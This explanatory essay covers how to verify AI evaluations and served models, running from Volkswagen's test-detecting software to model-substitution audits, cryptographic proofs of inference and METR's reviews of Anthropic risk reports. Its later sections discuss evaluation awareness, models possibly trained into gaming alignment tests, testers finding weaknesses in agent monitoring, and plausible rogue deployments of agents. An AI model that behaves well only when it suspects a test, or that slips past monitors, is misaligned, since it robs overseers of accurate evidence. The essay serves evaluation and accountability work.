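Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Volkswagen's cars had equipment to remove most of these gases, but using it fully had drawbacks, such as burning more fuel or wearing out parts. The company's engineers therefore wrote software with two modes. According to the US EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched the official test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. The rest of the time it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

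Checking Volkswagen's paperwork would not have exposed this, because the laboratory readings were genuine. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by fitting portable gas analysers to three diesel cars and driving them around California and beyond. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid for the work. The researchers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so ordinary driving conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagens' emissions.

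The road measurements showed a gap but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulators retested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the following year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software that cheated the tests.

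Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable instruments, as well as the laboratory test. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later 1.43 times. Manufacturers and authorities also test cars that customers have already been driving. Since 2020, national authorities have had to check a minimum number of vehicles on the market each year, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Manufacturers still know the range of temperatures and speeds permitted in the road test, but it is much harder to write software that recognises a road test than software that recognises a laboratory test.

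AI tests can be as easy to recognise as car emissions tests on rollers. Many use published questions, and evaluators often log in through accounts that the provider set up for them. Some AI models write that they suspect they are being tested, but a provider could give evaluators a different model without relying on such signs, because it controls which model answers each account.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

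In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training and uses to calculate its replies) anyone can download. Meta's announcement said Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The score put Maverick second on the site's leaderboard, but Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which was different from the model people could download.

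Meta had partly disclosed the difference by mentioning the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, revised its policies to stress that results should be reproducible, and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd. LMArena could run this second test because the weights were public. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own endpoint, the network address to which users send requests, LMArena would have had to trust Meta about which version was answering.

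*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. Providers could choose which variant's score to publish. Even if every vote is honest, the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may be genuine.

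LMArena disputed parts of the study and argued that it was not unfair for some providers to choose to test more variants than others. Even if every provider had the same opportunity, readers would still have seen a selected score. In the same month, the released version of OpenAI's o3 scored lower on a mathematics test than the company had announced for an earlier version.

### What a version name covers

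Meta's two Mavericks had different weights. But a hosted model can also behave differently when its weights stay the same, because the provider runs it as part of a larger service:

| Part of the service | What it does | A change that users may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | The provider trains the model further |
| Numerical precision | Sets how exactly the computer stores each number | A host rounds the weights to save memory, known as quantization |
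| System prompt | Gives the model instructions before the user's message | The provider adds a rule |
| Routing | Sends each request to a model or server | Some requests go to a cheaper model at busy times |
| Filters | Block dangerous requests or replies | The provider loosens a filter in one country |

Which parts of the system matter depends on the claim. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon mostly concerns the weights, especially if an attacker might steal them. A claim that customers cannot get such help also depends on the filters. If the provider removes the filters after an evaluator tested the model with them on, the test no longer supports the claim about customers, even though the weights are unchanged.

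Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a safety claim is of little use to later readers unless they can tell which system it describes. Software engineers solve this problem with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character changes the hash, so anyone can check whether they have the version that an auditor examined. A model's name doesn't allow this check, because it only tells the provider's computers where to send a request, and the provider can change what runs there.

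In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became unusually flattering. The company reversed the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

Providers also offer dated version names, which they describe as fixed. To see whether outsiders could confirm this, Ristea and Mavroudis used the system fingerprint, a code OpenAI attached to replies to identify the configuration behind them. Between March and May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 fingerprints. The number of different fingerprints per name ranged from 37, for a dated version, to 223. No fingerprint appeared in more than 19% of the replies for any name.

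OpenAI has not explained exactly what alters the code, and some of the variation could come from different hardware, so these changes do not mean that the company changed a model's weights 37 times. But an evaluator cannot use such a code to tell whether the tested version is still running, and OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) contrasts AI models with proprietary operating systems, whose components commonly have hashes that outsiders can check.

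### Comparing replies

A customer who suspects a host of substituting a different model can compare its replies with those of the genuine model, but the simplest methods work badly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked models to identify themselves. The models usually knew their family name, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make one company's model claim to be another's. Test scores were little better at revealing a substitution. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and a version with its weights rounded to 8 bits scored 77.8%.

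A test that requires identical replies would wrongly flag honest hosts. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to hosts and to their own copies of two models, with the usual randomness switched off, and the replies never matched exactly. Different chips and software round numbers differently, and one changed word early in a reply can change everything after it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compared how varied the replies were. The auditor picks a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia, and collects ten replies to each from the host and ten from a trusted copy. For any two replies to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions where they have the same token, a word or piece of a word. The auditor then calculates

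distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the host's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the host. If the models are the same, a reply from one and a reply from the other should also match in about 12 positions, so the distance is about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If those replies match in only 10 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4.

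Replies vary, so even identical models rarely give a distance of exactly zero. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the auditor repeatedly mixes all the replies together, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a distance as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the host is serving something different. An honest host has at most about a 5% chance of failing this test.

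In simulations, the test typically caught an altered model 77.4% of the time. It caught every swap between unrelated models, but only 75% of swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. That swap is tempting for a dishonest host because the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

The researchers then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They used a stricter 1% threshold and allowed for a common, mild form of rounding. Eleven endpoints served something measurably different from Meta's weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

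A company can fail a test without cheating, for example because it rounded the weights, added a hidden watermark to its text or misconfigured the software. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect replies. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that the company did not see the results before publication. The researchers released their software and data, so others can repeat the audit.

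Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can miss changes to a model. When Cai and colleagues tried the same method on small models with rounded weights, it caught the change less than 20% of the time. When they simulated a host that rounded the weights for only 20% of requests, the test did no better than chance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's. But it warned that a pass should not be read as "certifying faithful serving", since the test covers only the sampled replies.

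An auditor can run the test without the host's help, but needs replies from the genuine model for comparison. For an open model, the auditor can generate them from the weights. For a closed model, the auditor can compare a reseller's replies with those from the official service, but nobody outside the company has an independent copy of the model to check the official service against. Saving the official service's replies in January and repeating the prompts in June could reveal a change, but not whether the January model was the one advertised.

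### Log-probabilities and activation fingerprints

Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities along with the text, which makes a substitute model easier to spot. For example, two models may both write "Paris", but one may have given it a probability of 98% and the other 91%. Cai and colleagues considered log-probabilities the strongest software check they tried, sensitive enough to detect when a model's weights had been rounded.

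The auditor needs a copy of the weights to calculate the expected probabilities, and must allow for small differences caused by chips and software. The provider also has to supply its model's probabilities, and in March 2025, four of the 11 providers in the study's survey supplied none. A dishonest provider could stop supplying them, or route requests that look like audits to the genuine model.

TOPLOC, a method developed mainly at the company Prime Intellect, checks a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing a reply. Saving all of them would take too much space, so the provider keeps a fingerprint of the largest ones, about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (*TOPLOC*, 2025) designed the fingerprint to tolerate the small differences between chips that make exact comparisons fail.

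To check a reply, a verifier runs it through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. This takes much less computation than generating the reply, because a model can process all the words of an existing text at once. In the researchers' tests, *TOPLOC* caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. This is an excellent result, but it covers only the changes they tried.

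A provider could still save money by generating the reply with a cheap model and then running the expensive one over the finished text to obtain a genuine fingerprint. A verifier can make this harder by also checking whether the expensive model would have been likely to generate that text. The provider has to record fingerprints, and the verifier needs the model's weights. This method suits open models, but a company with secret weights would have to trust its auditor with a copy.

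### Trusted hardware

With trusted hardware, a provider can prove which model it is running without giving anyone the weights. Some recent chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter its contents. When the provider loads the software and weights, the chip hashes them and signs a statement containing the hashes. The sealed area also holds a key that signs each reply. A customer can check the signatures and compare the hashes with the ones an evaluator recorded. If the provider sends a request to another model outside the sealed area, the reply will lack a valid signature.

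The protection slows the model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 requests running at once, the chip produced 943 tokens a second with it and 971 without it, a loss of about 3%. With a single request the loss was 15%, but commercial providers usually handle many at a time. Providers would also need to manage the keys and publish enough of their software for outsiders to know what the hashes mean.

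The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's description of the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee. This matters more here than when a company rents a chip to protect its own data, because the provider under suspicion may own the building where the chips are. A provider with physical access and enough skill might extract a signing key and use it to sign replies from another model.

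### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptographic proofs don't rely on the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that works like a hash of the weights. After the model replies, the provider creates a proof that the committed weights produced that reply from that input. The customer's computer checks the proof, and a provider using different weights has practically no chance of producing a valid one. The proofs are zero-knowledge, which means the customer learns nothing about the weights except that the calculation was correct.

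For years this was far too slow for language models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best methods as thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

Researchers made rapid progress during 2026. DeepProve, one of the new systems, produced proofs for 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 on Google's newer Gemma 3. Its proofs took between 1 and 3.7 seconds to check. It reached 1,855 tokens a minute by sharing the work between several machines.

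In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve. Anthropic built it with researchers from two universities and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the downloadable model from the LMArena episode. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, and FlashProve does not have to do calculations for the unused ones.

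Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 seconds. Preparing the commitment took 39 minutes, but a provider has to do this only once for about 16 million requests.

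The speed figure counts all the tokens in a request, including the user's prompt, although the main test checked only one token of the reply. Sun (2026) reports in *17 Seconds to Verify an AI's True Identity*, a Chinese news report, that checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time. Counted by reply tokens alone, the speed was about 39 tokens a second, still far faster than DeepProve on much smaller models.

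Creating a proof took between 72 and 94 times as much chip time as an ordinary server needed to process the same requests. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens per request, roughly 750 English words, while many real requests contain many thousands of tokens. Anthropic converted the model's weights to whole numbers for the proofs, so a server using the usual arithmetic may sometimes choose a different word. The provider creates the proof after sending the reply, so a customer could act on a false reply before the check is complete.

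FlashProve's program could contain a mistake even if the mathematics behind it is right. Anthropic's team wrote the protocol and its security proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. But as Pogorelec notes, the team does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running program all match. Anthropic has released the code, so others can look for differences.

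Other methods give less certainty but require less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a random sample of the steps in a calculation, which cuts the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds. A single check can miss a substitution, so the method suits an auditor who can check the same provider many times. CommitLLM, also from 2026, leaves most of the work until an audit. The provider commits to the details of each reply when sending it, and reveals them only if someone asks for a check.

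### Fifty-nine random checks

Even an expensive proof becomes affordable if the provider has to produce one for only a few requests. Suppose a provider sends 5% of its requests to a cheaper model, and a check always exposes a substitute. The odds work as they did for Gujarat's back-checks, so for n random checks

chance of catching at least one substitution = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 59 checks the chance is just over 95%. The number of requests that the provider handles hardly matters, as long as it is large, but the share that it substitutes matters a great deal:

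| Share of requests sent to a substitute | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a service handles a million requests and each proof takes 72 times as much chip time as an ordinary request, 59 proofs would take about as much chip time as 4,250 ordinary requests, or 0.4% of the total.

If a check exposes a substitute only half the time, the auditor needs 119 checks instead of 59. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 1% of genuine replies, an honest provider has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 59 checks. Proofs and hardware signatures rarely raise false alarms, but an auditor who relies on statistical tests has to combine many replies before accusing a provider, so those tests are poor at finding a 5% substitution, as the simulation by Cai and colleagues suggests.

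The calculation also assumes that the provider cannot tell the checks from ordinary traffic. If the provider recognises all 59 and sends them to the genuine model, the auditor will miss the substitution, just as laboratories missed Volkswagen's excess emissions because the cars' software detected the tests. An auditor can send varied questions from ordinary-looking accounts, but Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider could learn the auditor's habits and tune its model to pass the checks it expects.

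A better approach is to choose the requests after the provider has answered them. Customers keep their replies, and the auditor picks 59 at random and demands a proof for each. The provider can't treat those requests differently because nobody had chosen them when it answered. A missing proof has to count as a failure, or the provider could blame a technical fault whenever the auditor picked a reply from the cheaper model. The auditor also has to choose from all customers. If the provider uses the cheaper model only in one country, checks on customers elsewhere won't detect it.

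### From the served model back to the tested one

Participants at a workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* thought it was feasible to prove which version of a model is running, and useful for showing whether outside evaluators had tested that version. Regulators could also use such proofs to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models, which *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists as one of FlashProve's uses.

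A proof that a reply came from a particular model does not show that evaluators tested that model. Suppose a provider gives evaluators a cautious model, then publishes a commitment to the weights of a less cautious one and serves it to everyone. Every customer's proof would be valid, because the provider is running the weights it committed to. The evaluators' report would also be accurate about the model they tested. Neither group would know that the two models were different.

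To close this gap, the provider has to publish the commitment before the safety tests, and the evaluators have to obtain proofs or hardware signatures for the replies they receive. The evaluators can then print the commitment in their report. A customer who finds the same commitment in the proof for a later reply knows that the tested weights produced that reply. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar proof for test scores, which shows that a fixed set of secret weights achieved a stated score on public questions.

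The rest of the service needs similar treatment. A customer who checks a FlashProve proof needs the model's full input, so a provider with a secret system prompt would have to reveal it or commit to it separately. The evaluators would also have to record which filters were on during testing, and someone would have to confirm the provider still uses them. If the provider retrains the model even slightly, the new weights will need a new commitment, and an evaluator must decide whether the old safety tests still apply.

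## Evaluation results: outside reruns of scores and METR's reviews of risk reports

Outsiders can check a published test score by running the test again, but a different result doesn't necessarily mean the original score was false. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that developed the test, ran the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

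### How o3 could score both 25% and 10%

Luck explains little of the 15-percentage-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. OpenAI probably used an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. With that many problems, the gap is about four times its standard error.

The o3 that customers received was not the model that OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI had also let the December model use much more computing power on each problem, which can raise a score a great deal. Suppose a test has 100 problems. A model always solves 8 of them, has a 10% chance of solving each of another 20 on any one attempt, and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem it scores 10 on average. If it makes 16 attempts and can recognise a correct answer when it finds one, its average score is

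8 + 20 × (1 − 0.9¹⁶) ≈ 24

The different problem sets may have contributed too, but they can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set included all of the earlier one, and o3 had failed every added problem, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%.

OpenAI could therefore produce the gap without saying anything false. It mentioned the heavy use of computing power when it announced the score, and its chart also showed a lower result close to the one Epoch AI later got. But OpenAI chose the higher result as its headline figure, and a customer who expected the released model to match it would have been disappointed.

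A rerun also can't show whether a company trained its model on the test. Any advantage a model gained from training on the questions will remain when someone else runs the test. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3. Because of the risk that a model could be trained on the test, Epoch AI kept the solutions to some problems from OpenAI.

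Newer models have since passed both of o3's scores. The company's and outsiders' figures were much closer in a comparison from November 2026. Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into an index, and had estimated that the index was rising about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models, recalculated the trend and got about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes the higher figure to newer models, used only inside Anthropic, that METR could include. METR took the test scores from Anthropic's records and did not run the unreleased models itself, so it checked Anthropic's analysis but not the tests.

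### When the model suspects a test

A rerun with the same version, computing budget and problems can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness, and recent models sometimes express it. It matters much more in tests of whether a model will deceive its users or break rules than in mathematics tests, where the model either finds the answer or doesn't. It could still affect a mathematics score if the model had some reason to hide its ability.

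Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but in only 5% of real tasks, the rates of misbehaviour are:

| | Runs without suspicion | Misbehaviour in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 4% | 0.4% |
| Real tasks | 95% | 9.5% |

A second laboratory that repeats the tests exactly will also find 0.4%. This would look like a successful replication, even though customers would see about 24 times as much misbehaviour.

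A real model that considers it might be in a test won't necessarily behave better. It may decide that it probably isn't in one, or act the same way regardless. Testers can look for an effect by comparing runs in which the model mentioned the possibility with runs in which it didn't. But if the model mentions it in 96% of runs, only 40 runs in a thousand have no mention. Those 40 may also come from more realistic scenarios, so they could differ from the rest in other ways. A model might also suspect a test without writing it down.

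Training rewards an AI model for behaving well in situations that look like tests, so the model might learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, had to write the software that recognised a laboratory test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies publish scores on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's safety claims about its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked the company to investigate evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, more deeply.

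### METR's first three reviews

Anthropic makes those safety claims in risk reports, which present evidence and an argument about how dangerous its models are. An outside reviewer can't rerun an argument, but can ask whether the evidence is accurate, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the company left out anything important.

METR's first review of a risk report was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report with and without redactions (passages removed before publication), answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR agreed with the conclusion. With both drafts, it could also check whether the redactions removed anything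 that would have changed a reader's mind.

The March 2026 review covered two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision, and published reviews of both. Readers could therefore see what METR thought of the report before Anthropic revised it. A review of the revised version alone would have made Anthropic's first attempt look better than it was.

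METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR said that the survey had too few participants, that its questions were too coarse, and that its framing could affect the answers. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

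Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. This made the evidence look slightly more favourable to the company than it was, but the survey's small size was probably a bigger problem. Suppose ten employees are asked whether the model could replace a researcher, and nine answer no and one leaves the question blank. If the nine are a random sample, up to 28% of all staff could plausibly think the answer is yes (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Counting the blank as a tenth no lowers that figure only to 26%. Either way, the sample is far too small to establish that almost nobody thinks so.

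The miscount shows why a reviewer needs the individual answers. Someone who read only the summary would see ten answers and no sign of a problem.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields, and by May nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Its agreement is therefore less useful to know about than its finding that Anthropic's report did not establish its own conclusion.

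Anthropic's argument depended heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. METR noted in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

METR has also tested safeguards directly. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks looking for ways around part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In October, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The testers found new weaknesses in both exercises. These tests are closer to Gujarat's back-checks than a document review is, because the testers made their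 own observations instead of relying on what the company had written.

### Silent exits and working relationships

In February and March 2026, METR tried a different format with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

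The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts that had required it to submit some reports for approval. But until a company approved the release of its confidential information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing the company's participation, an option METR called a silent exit.

Companies that drop out without public notice can bias a set of published assessments even if every assessment is accurate. Suppose six companies join and the two with the most worrying results drop out. The public then reads an honest report about the other four and has no reason to think the industry is any worse than the report suggests. Readers of the pilot could know only that four companies had stayed.

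Companies could also remove or disguise confidential details. METR told readers about these changes only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged not telling readers about some interesting supporting details that companies had removed.

METR explained that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, which influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

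Gujarat's auditors needed their clients' fees, whereas METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR can't buy access to a company's internal data, and a company that dislikes an assessment can refuse the next one, which can give even a well-funded evaluator a reason to be tactful.

### From a veto to redactions

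The terms began to change again in October 2026, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that allowed Anthropic to block publication or remove any part of the review. They called their review relatively lightweight because it relied only on the internal version of the August 2026 risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording after the company commented but did not change its conclusions.

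A company's veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who know that a harsh report might not appear may soften it in advance. Readers can't detect this by counting redactions. METR's account of the pilot suggests that such considerations affect its judgments.

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had started giving a METR team of embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company) access similar to that of its own employees. According to Akinai's Japanese news report (2026), the team had six people, with company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis.

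Anthropic can still keep certain categories of information private. It said that some material could help people who want to misuse AI, and that some was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution was to let evaluators see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The differences between three of the assessments show how much the terms varied within a single year:

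| Assessment | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Leave silently, or remove its own confidential information | About removals that METR judged highly relevant |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Block publication or remove any part | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
| Assessment of faster AI research, November | Remove any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |

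The November terms gave readers a useful protection by letting METR tell them when important information was missing, even though they could not see that information.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The November assessment grew out of an objection METR raised in May to Anthropic's February report. The report concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, but METR argued that AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do that. If each model helps the company build a better one sooner, safety work has less and less time to keep up.

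Anthropic addressed this possibility in its August 2026 risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR saw the private version, which gave a rather different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

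The public statement matched the estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would reasonably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic was some way below 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, for example, and was as likely to be too high as too low, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), quotes METR's overall judgment that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

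A factor of two also matters under Anthropic's own safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly explains the change. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had, though she had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

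In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

In Gujarat, readings that bunched just below the legal limit were a sign of false reports. A single figure just below a threshold is much weaker evidence, because an accurate figure can also fall there, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that Anthropic invented its number. But the company had a reason to prefer a number below two, and the public could not see how close to two it was. METR's correction appeared on 5 November, nearly three months after the original statement.

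### METR's own estimate

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR received no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

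Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work could be slower. METR said that a speedup closer to 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised it.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's index, which is based on one that Epoch AI designed. METR compared how fast it rose in the two periods:

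acceleration = yearly rise since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to what the index can show.

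The result also depends heavily on the rate of progress in the earlier period. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, an acceleration of 1.9. If Anthropic had understated its earlier progress and the true figure was 13.6 points a year, the acceleration would be only 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It suggested that Anthropic might have understated its earlier results, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

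Outsiders can't easily tell from public models whether progress has sped up for good. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make a lasting speedup more likely, but only Anthropic and its evaluators know their scores.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure of that figure.

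Taken literally, METR's central figures imply that Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without the additional help from AI, and at 2 times with it. That would make the additional contribution of AI a factor of about 1.7. AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so its total effect would be larger. METR's estimate of a doubling therefore doesn't by itself prove Anthropic's public statement wrong, because the two do not measure quite the same thing. Several other figures in the debate are also easy to confuse:

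| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research by August |
| 1.97 | The speedup METR calculated from one indicator in the private report |
| 1.9 | How much faster Anthropic's index has risen since October 2025 |
| 12 | How much faster staff felt an internal model made their own work |

The last figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emojis. METR treated it as very loose evidence. People may misjudge their own speed, and even if they prepare an experiment in a tenth of the time, they may still wait just as long for a training run.

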